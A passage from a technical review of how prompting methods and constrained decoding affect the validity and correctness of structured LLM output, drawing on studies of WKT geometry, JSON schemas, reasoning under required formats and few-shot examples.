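Formally, this closed line is only the path, not the area it encloses, so `POINT (2 2)` is disjoint from it. GPT-4 sometimes treated such a line as the enclosed area. The researchers recalculated the relations for 391 queries with closed lines, from all four prompts, treating the lines as polygons. In 223 of them, GPT-4's shape then had the requested relation. If all 223 had originally counted as errors, this confusion would account for about a fifth of all the wrong relations in the experiment. Adding a sentence about closed lines to the prompt might fix it, but none of the three additions was designed to provide one.

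The researchers wanted the shapes to help them search a map database by comparing text. They hoped that adding a made-up shape to a query would bring it closer to the stored shape they were looking for. With one zero-shot shape added, the right shape was among the top five results 23.8 percent of the time, up from 21.2 percent. Adding three shapes did no better than adding one. The team used only the zero-shot prompt for this step, so the search results don't show whether shapes from another prompt would have been more useful.

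### Naming a relation instead of drawing it

Examples looked more useful in the study's classification task. The model was given two shapes and had to name their relation in a fixed form, such as (Point, within, Polygon). This task included the relation "disjoint", which brings the number of combinations to 35 and implies 35 × 40 = 1,400 test cases. The temperature was 0 for the two OpenAI models and 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

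| Model | Prompt | Right format | Possible combination | Right relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Zero-shot | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.423 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Few-shot | 1 | 0.901 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 1 | 0.997 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4 | Few-shot | 1 | 0.992 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | Zero-shot | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.534 |

"Possible combination" is a domain rule. For example, the study's sample answer (Point, equals, LineString) has the right format but can't be true, because a point never equals a line. The last column shows accuracy among valid outputs only.

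Examples improved the format of answers from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. Its rates on 1,400 cases work out to about 57 format failures without examples and none with them, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Another zero-shot prompt, which judging by its label ("dim") added a rule about the dimensions of the shapes, did almost as well, with a format rate of 0.999. The examples didn't make GPT-3.5's answers more plausible, and slightly more of them named an impossible combination.

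GPT-4's format was already perfect, but with examples its accuracy at naming relations rose from 0.632 to 0.666, a gain of 1.9 standard errors. The evidence that examples helped here is about as strong as the evidence that they hurt when GPT-4 drew shapes, and neither is conclusive. The evidence for GPT-3.5's gain in accuracy is stronger, at nearly three standard errors. Examples may help more with naming because they show how to use seven fixed words, whereas the coordinates in a drawn example are useless for the next query and the model may copy them.

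DeepSeek-R1-14B broke the format most often, so it had the most room to improve. But it mostly did not follow the examples and reasoned in its usual way instead, and Ji and colleagues left out its few-shot results. Few-shot prompting may therefore look more reliable in this task than it was.

The researchers also tried *chain-of-thought* prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.610 with a plain instruction to think step by step and 0.627 with worked examples of the reasoning, both slightly below its accuracy with the ordinary zero-shot prompt. An early mistake, such as misjudging whether two interiors meet, carried through to the answer. Letting the model write more would therefore not necessarily have improved the self-check, which can help only if the model can recognise its own mistake.

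A third task, with no shapes, had GPT-4 translate everyday phrases into formal relations. It turned "share border with" into "touches" in all ten runs. For "is an enclave of", it gave the expected "touches" only once and usually chose "within", as most people would. The expected answer is "touches" because the surrounding town has a hole on the map where the enclave is, so the two only share a border. Adding the types of place to the prompt had mixed effects. Accuracy on "is bounded by" rose from 0.333 to 0.7 for pairs of cities, while accuracy on "is between" fell from 0.3 to 0 for pairs of towns.

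### One old model and one short format

Newer models are much better than GPT-4 at this kind of work. *Mind the Spatial Gap* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on editing shapes on city maps to meet a stated condition, such as making one shape touch another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 97.6 percent of the time when given the map as coordinates. If it did as well on the Madison queries, the scores in the relation column would also be near the maximum, and the four prompts would be almost impossible to tell apart.

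Other models still have much room for improvement. In the same test, Kimi K3 succeeded 85.1 percent of the time and the small InternVL3-8B only 19.5 percent. Averaged over all nine models, the error rate was 7.3 percent for recognising "touches" among four options and 71.2 percent for producing it by an edit. The editing task differs from the Madison experiment in that the models returned an operation, such as a move or a rotation, which software applied, and they got a second attempt if the first was unreadable or changed nothing. Ren and colleagues also didn't compare the four prompts.

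*From Symbolic to Geometric* (2026) also found fairly high validity but poor answers in open models asked about areas and distances. But validity isn't always close to perfect, even in geometry. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, the small model Gemma-2-9B gave a usable answer to only 110 of 158 problems because of formatting failures. *QSTRBench* (2026) tested 33 models on reasoning about space and time. On one set of relations between regions, 25 correctly answered every question about reversing a relation, yet 10 of the 33 sometimes broke the answer format or named a relation that doesn't exist.

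A single WKT shape is also an easy format. It has no field names, length limits or nested records, and many of the failures in Verma's tests involved these. To find out whether examples or self-checks make output more valid, researchers need tasks where the plain prompt fails often enough for another prompt to do better.

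## Describing the format without examples, and enforcing it during generation

Plain prompts fail more often on JSON than on single shapes, at least with small open models. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, gave nine such models school arithmetic problems and asked for a JSON record with two fields, the reasoning and the answer. The prompts contained no examples. The share of outputs that parsed in the required form ranged from 0.2 percent for Gemma2-9B to 98.6 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. (The number before the B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

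A developer faced with Gemma's result can reword the instruction, or can enforce the format during generation.

### The parts of a format instruction

The format instruction in a zero-shot prompt can have three parts:

| Part | For the lamp order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the format | "Reply in JSON." | Field names, types and limits |
| The schema | The lamp-order schema, in full | Whether to write "lamp" or "lamps" |
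| Rules in words | "Write the item in the singular." | Anything the developer didn't foresee |

Given only the name, a model might reasonably reply `{"product": "lamp", "qty": 2}`, which parses but has the wrong fields. The parts can overlap, because JSON Schema lets a developer describe each field in words.

Small changes to the instruction can greatly change how often the output parses. Nguyen's team also tried telling models to reason in ordinary text first and then give a JSON record containing only the answer. Gemma2-9B's parse rate rose from 0.2 to 99.8 percent, and Llama3-8B's from 58.7 to 99.4 percent. Under the first instruction, models had often written their reasoning before the record instead of inside it, or put a code fence around the record. Gemma could evidently write JSON even when its parse rate was 0.2 percent. The second instruction is also an easier test, since the record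 has only one field and the check has to accept text before it. Even so, Qwen3.5-2B's rate fell from 82.2 to 63.1 percent.

### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Suppose the shop enforces its schema, the software writes the fields in the schema's order, and the model has got this far:

```text
{"item": "lamp", "quantity":
```

The software first works out the *grammar state*, a record of the text's current position in the format. Here, a curly bracket is open, the item is complete, the value for the quantity comes next, and the city and date have not been written yet.

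Next it finds the allowed tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a token as valid if at least one continuation after it completes a text in the format. The token `2` is valid because `2, "city": "Oslo", "date": "2026-05-03"}` would complete the record. A quotation mark or a `0` is invalid because nothing that follows it could complete the record.

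After masking the other tokens, the software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. This scaling is called *renormalising*:

$$P_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{Z} \text{ if token } t \text{ is allowed, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Z is the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens. With invented figures:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
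|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | 0.60 | yes | 0.60 / 0.66 = 0.91 |
| `"` (the start of "two") | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `3` | 0.06 | yes | 0.06 / 0.66 = 0.09 |
| `0` | 0.04 | no | 0 |

Masking leaves the right quantity ten times as likely as the wrong one, because the mask doesn't depend on how many lamps the customer wants.

The sampling procedure picks a token, say 2, and the software updates the state. Another digit or a comma can follow, but a closing bracket can't, because two required fields are missing. After the comma, the next text must be `"city": "`, and some tools insert forced text like this without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues on schemas for calling software functions, the tool Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token this way, compared with 15.4 without enforcement. Another tool, Outlines, took 30.3, so enforcement can also slow generation.

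A mask checks only whether the text can still become a valid record. Suppose a customer orders 1,200 lamps and the model starts to write the number with a comma. The mask allows the comma after the 1 because a comma can also end the value. The model would then write 200, but the format requires a field name next, so the mask blocks it. The finished record orders one lamp. Without the mask, the parser would have reported an error at `1,200`, and a clerk could have fixed it. Geng's team gives a similar hypothetical example, in which the mask blocks the comma in 89,000 and the model writes 890000.

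### What enforcement can guarantee

| Level | Does enforcement guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| It parses | Yes, if the model finishes the record |
| It fits the schema | Only for the schema rules that the tool enforces |
| It obeys the rules of its domain | Only for rules in the schema, such as a stock list |
| It runs | No |
| It matches the request | No |

The first condition matters because a model can reach its length limit in the middle of a string. With enforcement, Qwen3.5-2B's parse rate on two-field arithmetic records rose only from 82.2 to 88.4 percent. A 600-token limit probably cut off many of the outputs that still failed to parse.

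The second condition matters more, because tools support different parts of JSON Schema. Geng's team collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six tools on most of the collection. For each schema, they checked whether the tool accepted it and whether the output then complied. These are the shares of all schemas that ended in a compliant output, for function calls and for three sets of increasing size from the code-sharing site GitHub:

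| Method | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

The prompt was a short instruction with two examples. The model was Llama-3.2-1B in every row except the last, where OpenAI's service used its own model. Outlines did worse than the prompt alone on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limits. OpenAI's figures are low because its service refused many schemas. It accepted only 9 percent of the hard ones, but its output complied with all of those.

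A tool can also accept a schema but enforce the wrong rules, which is harder to notice than a refusal. A tool that ignores "minimum" would let a quantity of 0 through, and one that is too strict could block the right answer. Geng's team tested for such errors with the official JSON Schema test suite. XGrammar let invalid data through in 38 of the suite's 45 categories. Guidance did so in only one, but it failed to process some schemas in 25. A shop that relies on enforcement should therefore still run a validator afterwards.

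These results date from January 2025, and the tools have changed since, but gaps remain. In 2026, Li and colleagues had to rewrite 6 of 99 schemas before their software could enforce them, and for 5 others they could enforce only the general grammar of JSON.

Their experiment shows how much the choice of rules matters. Three very small models wrote records with no enforcement, with JSON's grammar enforced, and with a grammar built from each schema enforced. A record counted as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly.

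| Model | No enforcement | JSON grammar | Schema grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55 of 99 | 56 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 28 | 29 | 56 |

The JSON grammar made almost no difference, so misplaced brackets and quotation marks were not the main problem. The researchers removed code fences before checking; leaving them in would have made the first column look worse. The schema grammar doubled the number of correct records from the smallest model. Qwen's gain of three records could easily be luck. Presumably the models often produced the right values but put them under the wrong names or in the wrong types.

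A general SQL grammar also helped little with database queries. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 23.1 to 24.9 percent for Llama and from 21.1 to 21.2 percent for Qwen.

### The same prompt with and without enforcement

Tenckhoff and colleagues found less benefit with mostly larger models. They had 22 open models turn 995 messages, such as IT support requests and equipment loans, into JSON records under five conditions, which gave 21,890 outputs per condition.

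| Format description in the prompt | Enforced | Correct | Mistakes | Errors | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | JSON grammar | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example | Nothing | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example | JSON grammar | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| None | Schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema and example | Schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

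"Correct" and "failed" are counts of outputs. "Mistakes" are wrong values or extra fields, and "errors" are missing values or fields, so one output can contain several of each.

When the prompt contained the schema and an example, enforcing the schema removed nearly all the failures, but mistakes rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of this rise comes from how mistakes are counted, because a failed output has no values to mark as wrong, while the same output in valid form may have several. Enforcement made 1,579 failed outputs valid, and if all the extra mistakes were in those, they would have averaged about four each.

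Some of the damage was real, though. DeepSeek-R1-14B wrote 433 correct records with the prompt alone, but only 364 with enforcement. It had only one failure with the prompt alone, so there was almost nothing for enforcement to fix. DeepSeek-R1 models normally reason before they answer, and enforcing a schema from the first token may have prevented this. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, which the team tested for comparison, also had more faulty records with enforcement (555, up from 473).

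By contrast, enforcement helped the smallest DeepSeek model, which wrote at most 205 correct records with the prompt alone and 390 with enforcement. The totals of 7,791 and 7,646 are nearly equal because enforcement helped some models and hurt others.

To rank the conditions, the team gave 10 points for a correct record and took off 1 for a mistake, 2 for an error and 15 for a failure. By this rule, the prompt alone was best for 11 models and the same prompt with schema enforcement was best for 8. But in total points across all models, enforcement scored higher, with 53,200 to 34,026. The prompt alone did very badly with a few models, especially small ones in Microsoft's Phi family.

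None of the five conditions is purely zero-shot. Every prompt that described the format included an example as well as the schema, so the results can't show how well a description works by itself.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to answer in formats such as JSON. A critic of constrained decoding could build the following argument on that result:

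1. A model solves a multi-step problem more reliably if it writes out the steps, because each token depends on the text before it.
2. A required format leaves less room for the steps, or forces them into an awkward form.
3. Accuracy therefore falls when a developer requires a format.
4. The fall comes from blocking tokens, so developers should avoid constrained decoding when a task needs reasoning.

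Ray gives a concrete explanation of the second step for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. These models may need to write out partial results, and a rigid schema forces them to write these inside field names, quoted strings and brackets designed for software.

The published reply is Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, which makes structured-output tools, and so has an interest in the answer. Geng and colleagues summarise the reply as attributing the decline to poor prompts, missing context and badly made schemas.

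Geng's team then ran three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and Llama-3.1-8B. Each record had a reasoning field before the answer field. On school arithmetic, the model got 80.1 percent right without enforcement and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with it, depending on the tool. On the other two tasks, accuracy rose slightly or didn't change. Guidance, whose project publishes the benchmark, did best on all three tasks, but the other tools didn't lower accuracy either. These results are evidence against the fourth step. They don't settle the third, because the team didn't test free-text answers.

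Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did include one. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for the answers in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON. They marked correct answers as right even when the format was broken.

| Condition | Valid format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
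| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and blocking tokens added only 1.6 points to it. Putting a schema, examples or both in the prompt didn't close the gap. The third step of the argument therefore holds for these models, but the fourth mostly doesn't.

Lee's team also has evidence for the second step. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71 percent of cases, and models were most likely to lose a right answer when the format had made their output much shorter or much longer. Asking for a format seems to change how much reasoning the model writes, even when no software restricts its output.

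The table may also understate how useful enforcement is to a developer, who can't use a correct answer in a broken format. If validity and accuracy were unrelated, about 32 percent of outputs would be both valid and correct without enforcement (0.557 × 0.573), and about 51 percent with it (0.922 × 0.557).

Newer commercial models showed little or no loss in accuracy. Asking for a format without enforcing it raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. The third step therefore does not hold for all language models, though Lee and colleagues tested too few commercial models to say how common the exceptions are.

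In one case, blocking tokens clearly reduced accuracy. When the software enforced XML, another data format, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9 percent to about 29.5 percent. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. This did not happen with enforced JSON, perhaps because the model's training for enforced output had concentrated on JSON.

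Instructions about structure can also harm models trained for one narrow job. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) had 18 models write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They compared the benchmarks' own prompts with a structured prompt that set out the inputs and outputs in a fixed form, and measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right. The structured prompt changed the commercial models' scores by at most 3.4 points on the two benchmarks. VeriThoughts-14B, a model trained specially for Verilog, lost 28.5 and 31.5 points. The general coding model DeepSeek-Coder lost 34.0 and 16.9, but an added instruction to reason first turned both losses into gains of nearly 4 points. The same instruction didn't reverse the losses for VeriThoughts-14B, which may have lost some of its general ability to follow instructions.

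### When blocking tokens cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues prove that enforcement does no harm under certain conditions. Let Y be the right answer, written as T tokens, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to it. Renormalising divides by each of these in turn:

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T} \geq P(Y)$$

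Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of the right answer either rises or stays the same. In the lamp example, the probability of the right quantity rose from 0.60 to 0.91.

The proof assumes that the format allows the right answer and that the reasoning before the answer is the same with and without enforcement. If the software also enforces a format on the reasoning, the proof no longer applies, and Nguyen's team agrees that accuracy can then rise or fall. The proof also counts a right answer in the wrong form as incorrect. Lee's team counted such answers as right and had models reason inside the enforced format, so the 1.6-point loss they found doesn't contradict the proof.

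Nguyen's team tested models on the same arithmetic problems with both instructions described earlier. All prompts were zero-shot. Enforcement included a rule that the answer must be a non-negative whole number. Answers that didn't parse counted as wrong.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | The same, enforced | Free reasoning, then JSON | The same, record enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
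| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |

Enforcing the format raised accuracy in every pair, mostly by preventing answers from coming out in an unusable form. All four models did at least as well when they reasoned freely before producing an enforced record as when they produced an entirely enforced record.

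The difference was far larger on a task where the model has to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B got 2.0 percent right with the whole record enforced, compared with 71.0 percent when it reasoned freely first and the schema also required exactly four letters. Without the four-letter rule, enforcing the record after free reasoning gave 53.6 percent, the same as no enforcement. The rule fixed answers such as "H E N E", where the model had put spaces between the correct letters. A schema can therefore improve correctness when the developer knows something about the answer in advance.

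A model can reason freely and then produce formatted output in a single request. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, the software let the model write freely and enforced the format only after a trigger token. Every output was valid, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens. Lee's team instead used a second request to reformat a free answer, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

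### What is left for the prompt

Even if software guarantees the syntax, the prompt still has to describe what the model should write. When Tenckhoff and colleagues enforced the schema, the models they tested wrote 6,129 correct records without a description in the prompt and 7,646 when the prompt included the schema and an example. Lee's team left out the condition with enforcement and no description because the output was incoherent.

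This is probably because a mask removes tokens but gives the model no information about the format that follows. If the model would otherwise have started with "Sure, here is your order", it may have given an opening curly bracket a probability of 0.001. If the bracket is the only token allowed, renormalising raises that to 1, and the model then has to continue a text to which it had assigned a very low probability. A description in the prompt makes the allowed tokens more likely before the mask is applied, so the mask changes the probabilities less.

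The prompt also has to specify choices that the schema leaves open, such as using the singular "lamp", and ask for 1200 without a comma. If the task needs reasoning, the prompt has to ask for it, and the format has to leave room for it before the answer.

Missing information needs a rule too. Suppose a customer writes "please send two lamps by 3 May" and gives no city. Without enforcement, the model might ask for the city, which a clerk could understand but the ordering software couldn't read. With enforcement, the mask blocks the question, and blocks the closing bracket until the record contains a city. The model then has to write some string there, and any string is valid, including an invented answer such as "Oslo". The shop can avoid this by allowing an empty city in the schema and telling the model in the prompt to leave it empty when the customer hasn't named one.

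## Correct examples in the prompt

A developer can handle orders that don't include a city by writing a rule or by showing the model such an order next to a record with an empty city field. An example takes less explaining, but the model then has to infer which features of the example matter.

### What a model can pick up from an example

The few-shot lamp prompt includes the message "I'd like four chairs delivered to Bergen by 20 June" and its record. A model could pick up four kinds of information from this pair:

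| Kind of information | In the chair order |
|---|---|
| Surface format | A bare record in curly brackets, with no greeting or code fence |
| Allowed answers | The item has the name used in the stock list, "chair" |
| Mapping from input to output | "four" becomes 4, and 20 June gets the year 2026 |
| Accidental pattern | The quantity is the first number in the message |

The surface format mainly affects whether the output is valid, and the mapping mainly affects whether it is correct. The allowed answers can affect both.

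An accidental pattern in the examples causes errors only when a message doesn't follow it. Suppose a customer writes "for a party on 3 May, please send two lamps to Oslo". A model that takes the first number as the quantity will record three lamps, and the record will still pass the schema. More examples can rule out the pattern, but only if at least one of them doesn't follow it. The shop's other example, "one desk for Turku, needed by 9 May", doesn't help because it also puts the quantity first.

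### Examples with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues tested how much correct labels in the examples matter. In tasks where the model picks one of a few labels, they replaced them with random ones, so a review praising a film might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell only slightly, and the models still did better than with no examples. The researchers concluded that examples help largely by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format.

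Later work limits that conclusion. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) credits Wei and colleagues (2023) with showing that larger models can infer a new mapping from the examples in a prompt. A larger model may therefore follow wrong labels that a smaller one would ignore.

The 2022 result is also especially likely to hold for labelling reviews, because a model can tell praise from criticism without examples and mostly needs the names of the labels. An order record depends on more specific choices, such as which number in the message is the quantity, and a wrong example could mislead the model about those.

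### Do examples show a format better than words?

A developer who wants valid output might argue for examples like this:

1. A written description leaves details of the format open.
2. An example fills in those details, and the model copies them.
3. A better description would not work as well.
4. The developer should therefore add examples.

Descriptions leave gaps and are sometimes wrong. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks without examples. The prompt for bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, included the instruction to respond "only with the single word answer". But the answer to 52 of the 1,000 puzzles is a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that obeyed the instruction got them wrong. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52.

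An example clarifies only the details it happens to contain. One with a two-word answer would have revealed the problem, but four puzzles picked at random would have had only a 1 − 0.948⁴, or about 19 percent, chance of including at least one such route.

There is some evidence that models copy a format from examples, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do in the geometry study. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, had five small open models turn 90 app reviews into a software specification, a document that sets out what a program should do. One of the researchers scored from 1 to 5 how well each document followed the expected structure:

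| Model | Zero-shot | With examples | With written constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Examples raised the score for three models, while written constraints, including a required structure, raised it for none. This only weakly supports the third step of the argument, because each gain is one point from one rater.

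Desai's team found the opposite with a simpler format. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, whether online comments were toxic. They gave it zero, two or four examples, with or without a *system prompt*, a general instruction that comes before the user's request. The system prompt told the model to respond only with "True" or "False".

Without the system prompt or examples, almost none of the answers were usable. Adding only examples made many more usable, though a noticeable share still failed. The system prompt alone brought failures close to zero, and adding examples to it made little difference to accuracy. For this model and task, a better description helped more than examples did.

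The two results are compatible. One sentence can fully describe a format with two allowed answers, but a document with several sections is harder to describe. Models also differ in how well they follow instructions; Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept using code fences that Verma's prompt had forbidden.

Half of the examples in the toxicity test had the answer "True", but only 10.8 percent of the real comments did. Without the system prompt, adding examples moved the model's answers towards an even split between "True" and "False". An even split would have made at least 39.2 percent of the answers wrong (50 minus 10.8), even if the model had identified every toxic comment. With the system prompt, adding examples hardly changed the answers.

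### Examples and correct values

Examples can also help a model choose the right values. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) had 15 open models extract data from seven sets of pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech, for a total of 105 combinations of model and set.

The researchers compared prompts with zero, one and three randomly chosen examples. They also tried more elaborate methods, namely chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and a prompt graph. *Self-consistency* has the model answer several times and combines the results, usually by majority vote. A *prompt graph* splits the task into smaller questions, some of which depend on earlier answers.

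| Method | Times ranked first | Gain over zero-shot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6 | – | – |
| One example | 13 | 6.5% | 0.8 to 12.3 |
| Three examples | 28 | 5.1% | 2.4 to 7.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 10 | 8.2% | 2.2 to 14.2 |
| Self-consistency | 11 | 6.1% | 2.4 to 9.9 |
| Prompt graph | 37 | 12.7% | 8.6 to 16.8 |

The gains are in a score for correctness, which measures how closely the extracted values match those of medical experts. More valid output may account for some of the gains, since unreadable output would presumably score badly, but the researchers don't report format failures separately.

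The table probably overstates the gain a developer can expect, because each figure seems, from the study's description, to cover only the cases where that method performed best. If so, a developer who has to choose a method in advance would gain less on average. The study's abstract gives a gain of 13 percent for few-shot prompts, which doesn't match the detailed results. The intervals for one and three examples overlap, so the figures don't show that one example is better than three.

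The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.76 on English reports about soft-tissue tumours and 0.70 on Dutch ones. Human annotators also agreed less on the Dutch reports (0.68, against 0.73 on the English ones), so those reports may have been harder to interpret. A prompt with three examples worked best on the English reports, and a prompt graph worked best on the Dutch ones. Spaanderman and colleagues don't report the gain from examples in each language, so it isn't clear whether examples help more in one than the other.

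The prompt's effect also varied by task and accounted for 0.2 to 35 percent of the variation in scores. Speed may matter to a hospital too. A prompt with three examples took an average of 4.5 seconds per report, and a prompt graph took 37.6 seconds.

Dąbrowski and colleagues saw a similar difference between tasks when their five models sorted app reviews. They scored the models with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the labels a model assigns are right and it finds most of the reviews that should have each label. Examples raised the average from 0.59 to 0.68 when the labels were "feature request", "bug report" and "other". More than half of that gain came from Llama 2, which rose from 0.32 to 0.57. When the labels were software qualities such as usability and reliability, the average rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. Reviews often only hint at these qualities,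 and a few examples may not be enough to show how to tell them apart.

### When more examples hurt

*VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) tested whether adding more examples to the prompt helps a model write code that builds objects out of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The prompt described 47 functions that the code could use. Software ran the code, and people judged from pictures whether the object had the right shape.

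The usual prompt had two or three minimal examples, and a longer one had five or more. These are the shares of correct shapes on artistic tasks, such as building an animal:

| Model | 2–3 examples | 5 or more examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 94.9% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.2% | 44.0% |

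The percentages suggest about 80 outputs per prompt for each model. If so, GPT-5's fall is about one output, which could easily be luck. Sonnet 4.5's fall is nearly three standard errors and GPT-5 Chat's is more than five, so those are unlikely to be luck.

Zheng and Bordes conclude that extra examples help weak models and hurt strong ones. Their conclusion doesn't fit the table very well, because GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini were among the strongest models and barely changed. Zheng and Bordes suggest that the other models lost track of the task in a longer prompt or copied the examples too closely, but they didn't test either explanation.

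The extra examples also covered more functions and unusual cases, so their complexity, rather than their number, may have made the results worse.

It is also unclear whether the longer prompt made the code less valid or only less correct. In the main test, about two-thirds of Sonnet 4.5's failures had no visible object. If the same was true with the longer prompt, many of the additional failures were programs that crashed or drew nothing. Gemini may have improved because fewer of its programs crashed or drew nothing. Models often invented plausible names for functions that didn't exist, and more examples would have shown them more of the real names.

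In another experiment, examples improved the format while the answers stayed poor. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) asked a very small model, Gemma 3 1B, about compass directions. For instance, someone on the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, but someone on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east. The model had to reply with one of eight directions.

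Without examples, the model answered 4.4 percent of questions correctly, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Most of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question. With 16 examples covering all six types of question, it began giving a single direction in lower case, and accuracy rose to 11.4 percent, still no better than guessing.

When all 16 examples were about lakes and the test used the other five question types, accuracy fell from 7.35 to 3.75 percent. Andreakis and colleagues say that the model had learned a false shortcut from the lake examples. In lake questions, the answer is always the opposite of the shore's direction. The same rule works for three of the other five types, so a model that applied it everywhere would have scored about 60 percent. A copy of the model that the researchers retrained on lake questions scored 58.7 percent. The model with 16 examples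 must therefore have picked up some other pattern or become confused in another way.

Using 400 examples raised accuracy on the same test to 12.8 percent, but the model answered "south" to 3,380 of the 4,800 questions. Always answering "south" would have scored about 12.5 percent. The answers had the right form, but the model had learned almost nothing about directions.

### Choosing similar examples

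Instead of using the same examples every time, software can pick the ones most similar to each new message. An *embedding model* first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the lists, often by their *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a| \, |b|}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the lamp order is (3, 4), a chair order is (4, 3) and a complaint is (4, −3). Each arrow has a length of 5. The lamp and chair orders have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while the lamp order and the complaint have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The software would put the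 chair order in the prompt rather than the complaint.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared fixed examples with examples chosen for each question. They gave GPT-4o-mini 1,200 questions from six datasets, on topics such as arithmetic, logic and fact-checking. One prompt contained every available example, and another contained only the five most similar to the question.

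| Examples available | All in the prompt | Five most similar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| 200 | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| 300 | 76.9% | 78.3% |

The zero-shot prompt scored 74.5 percent. Five similar examples did about as well as hundreds of fixed ones, with a far shorter prompt. The gap between 78.3 and 76.9 percent is only 17 questions, and Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best method and the runner-up in any dataset. Examples didn't always help. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the zero-shot prompt scored highest, at 90.0 percent.

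### Correct examples that mislead

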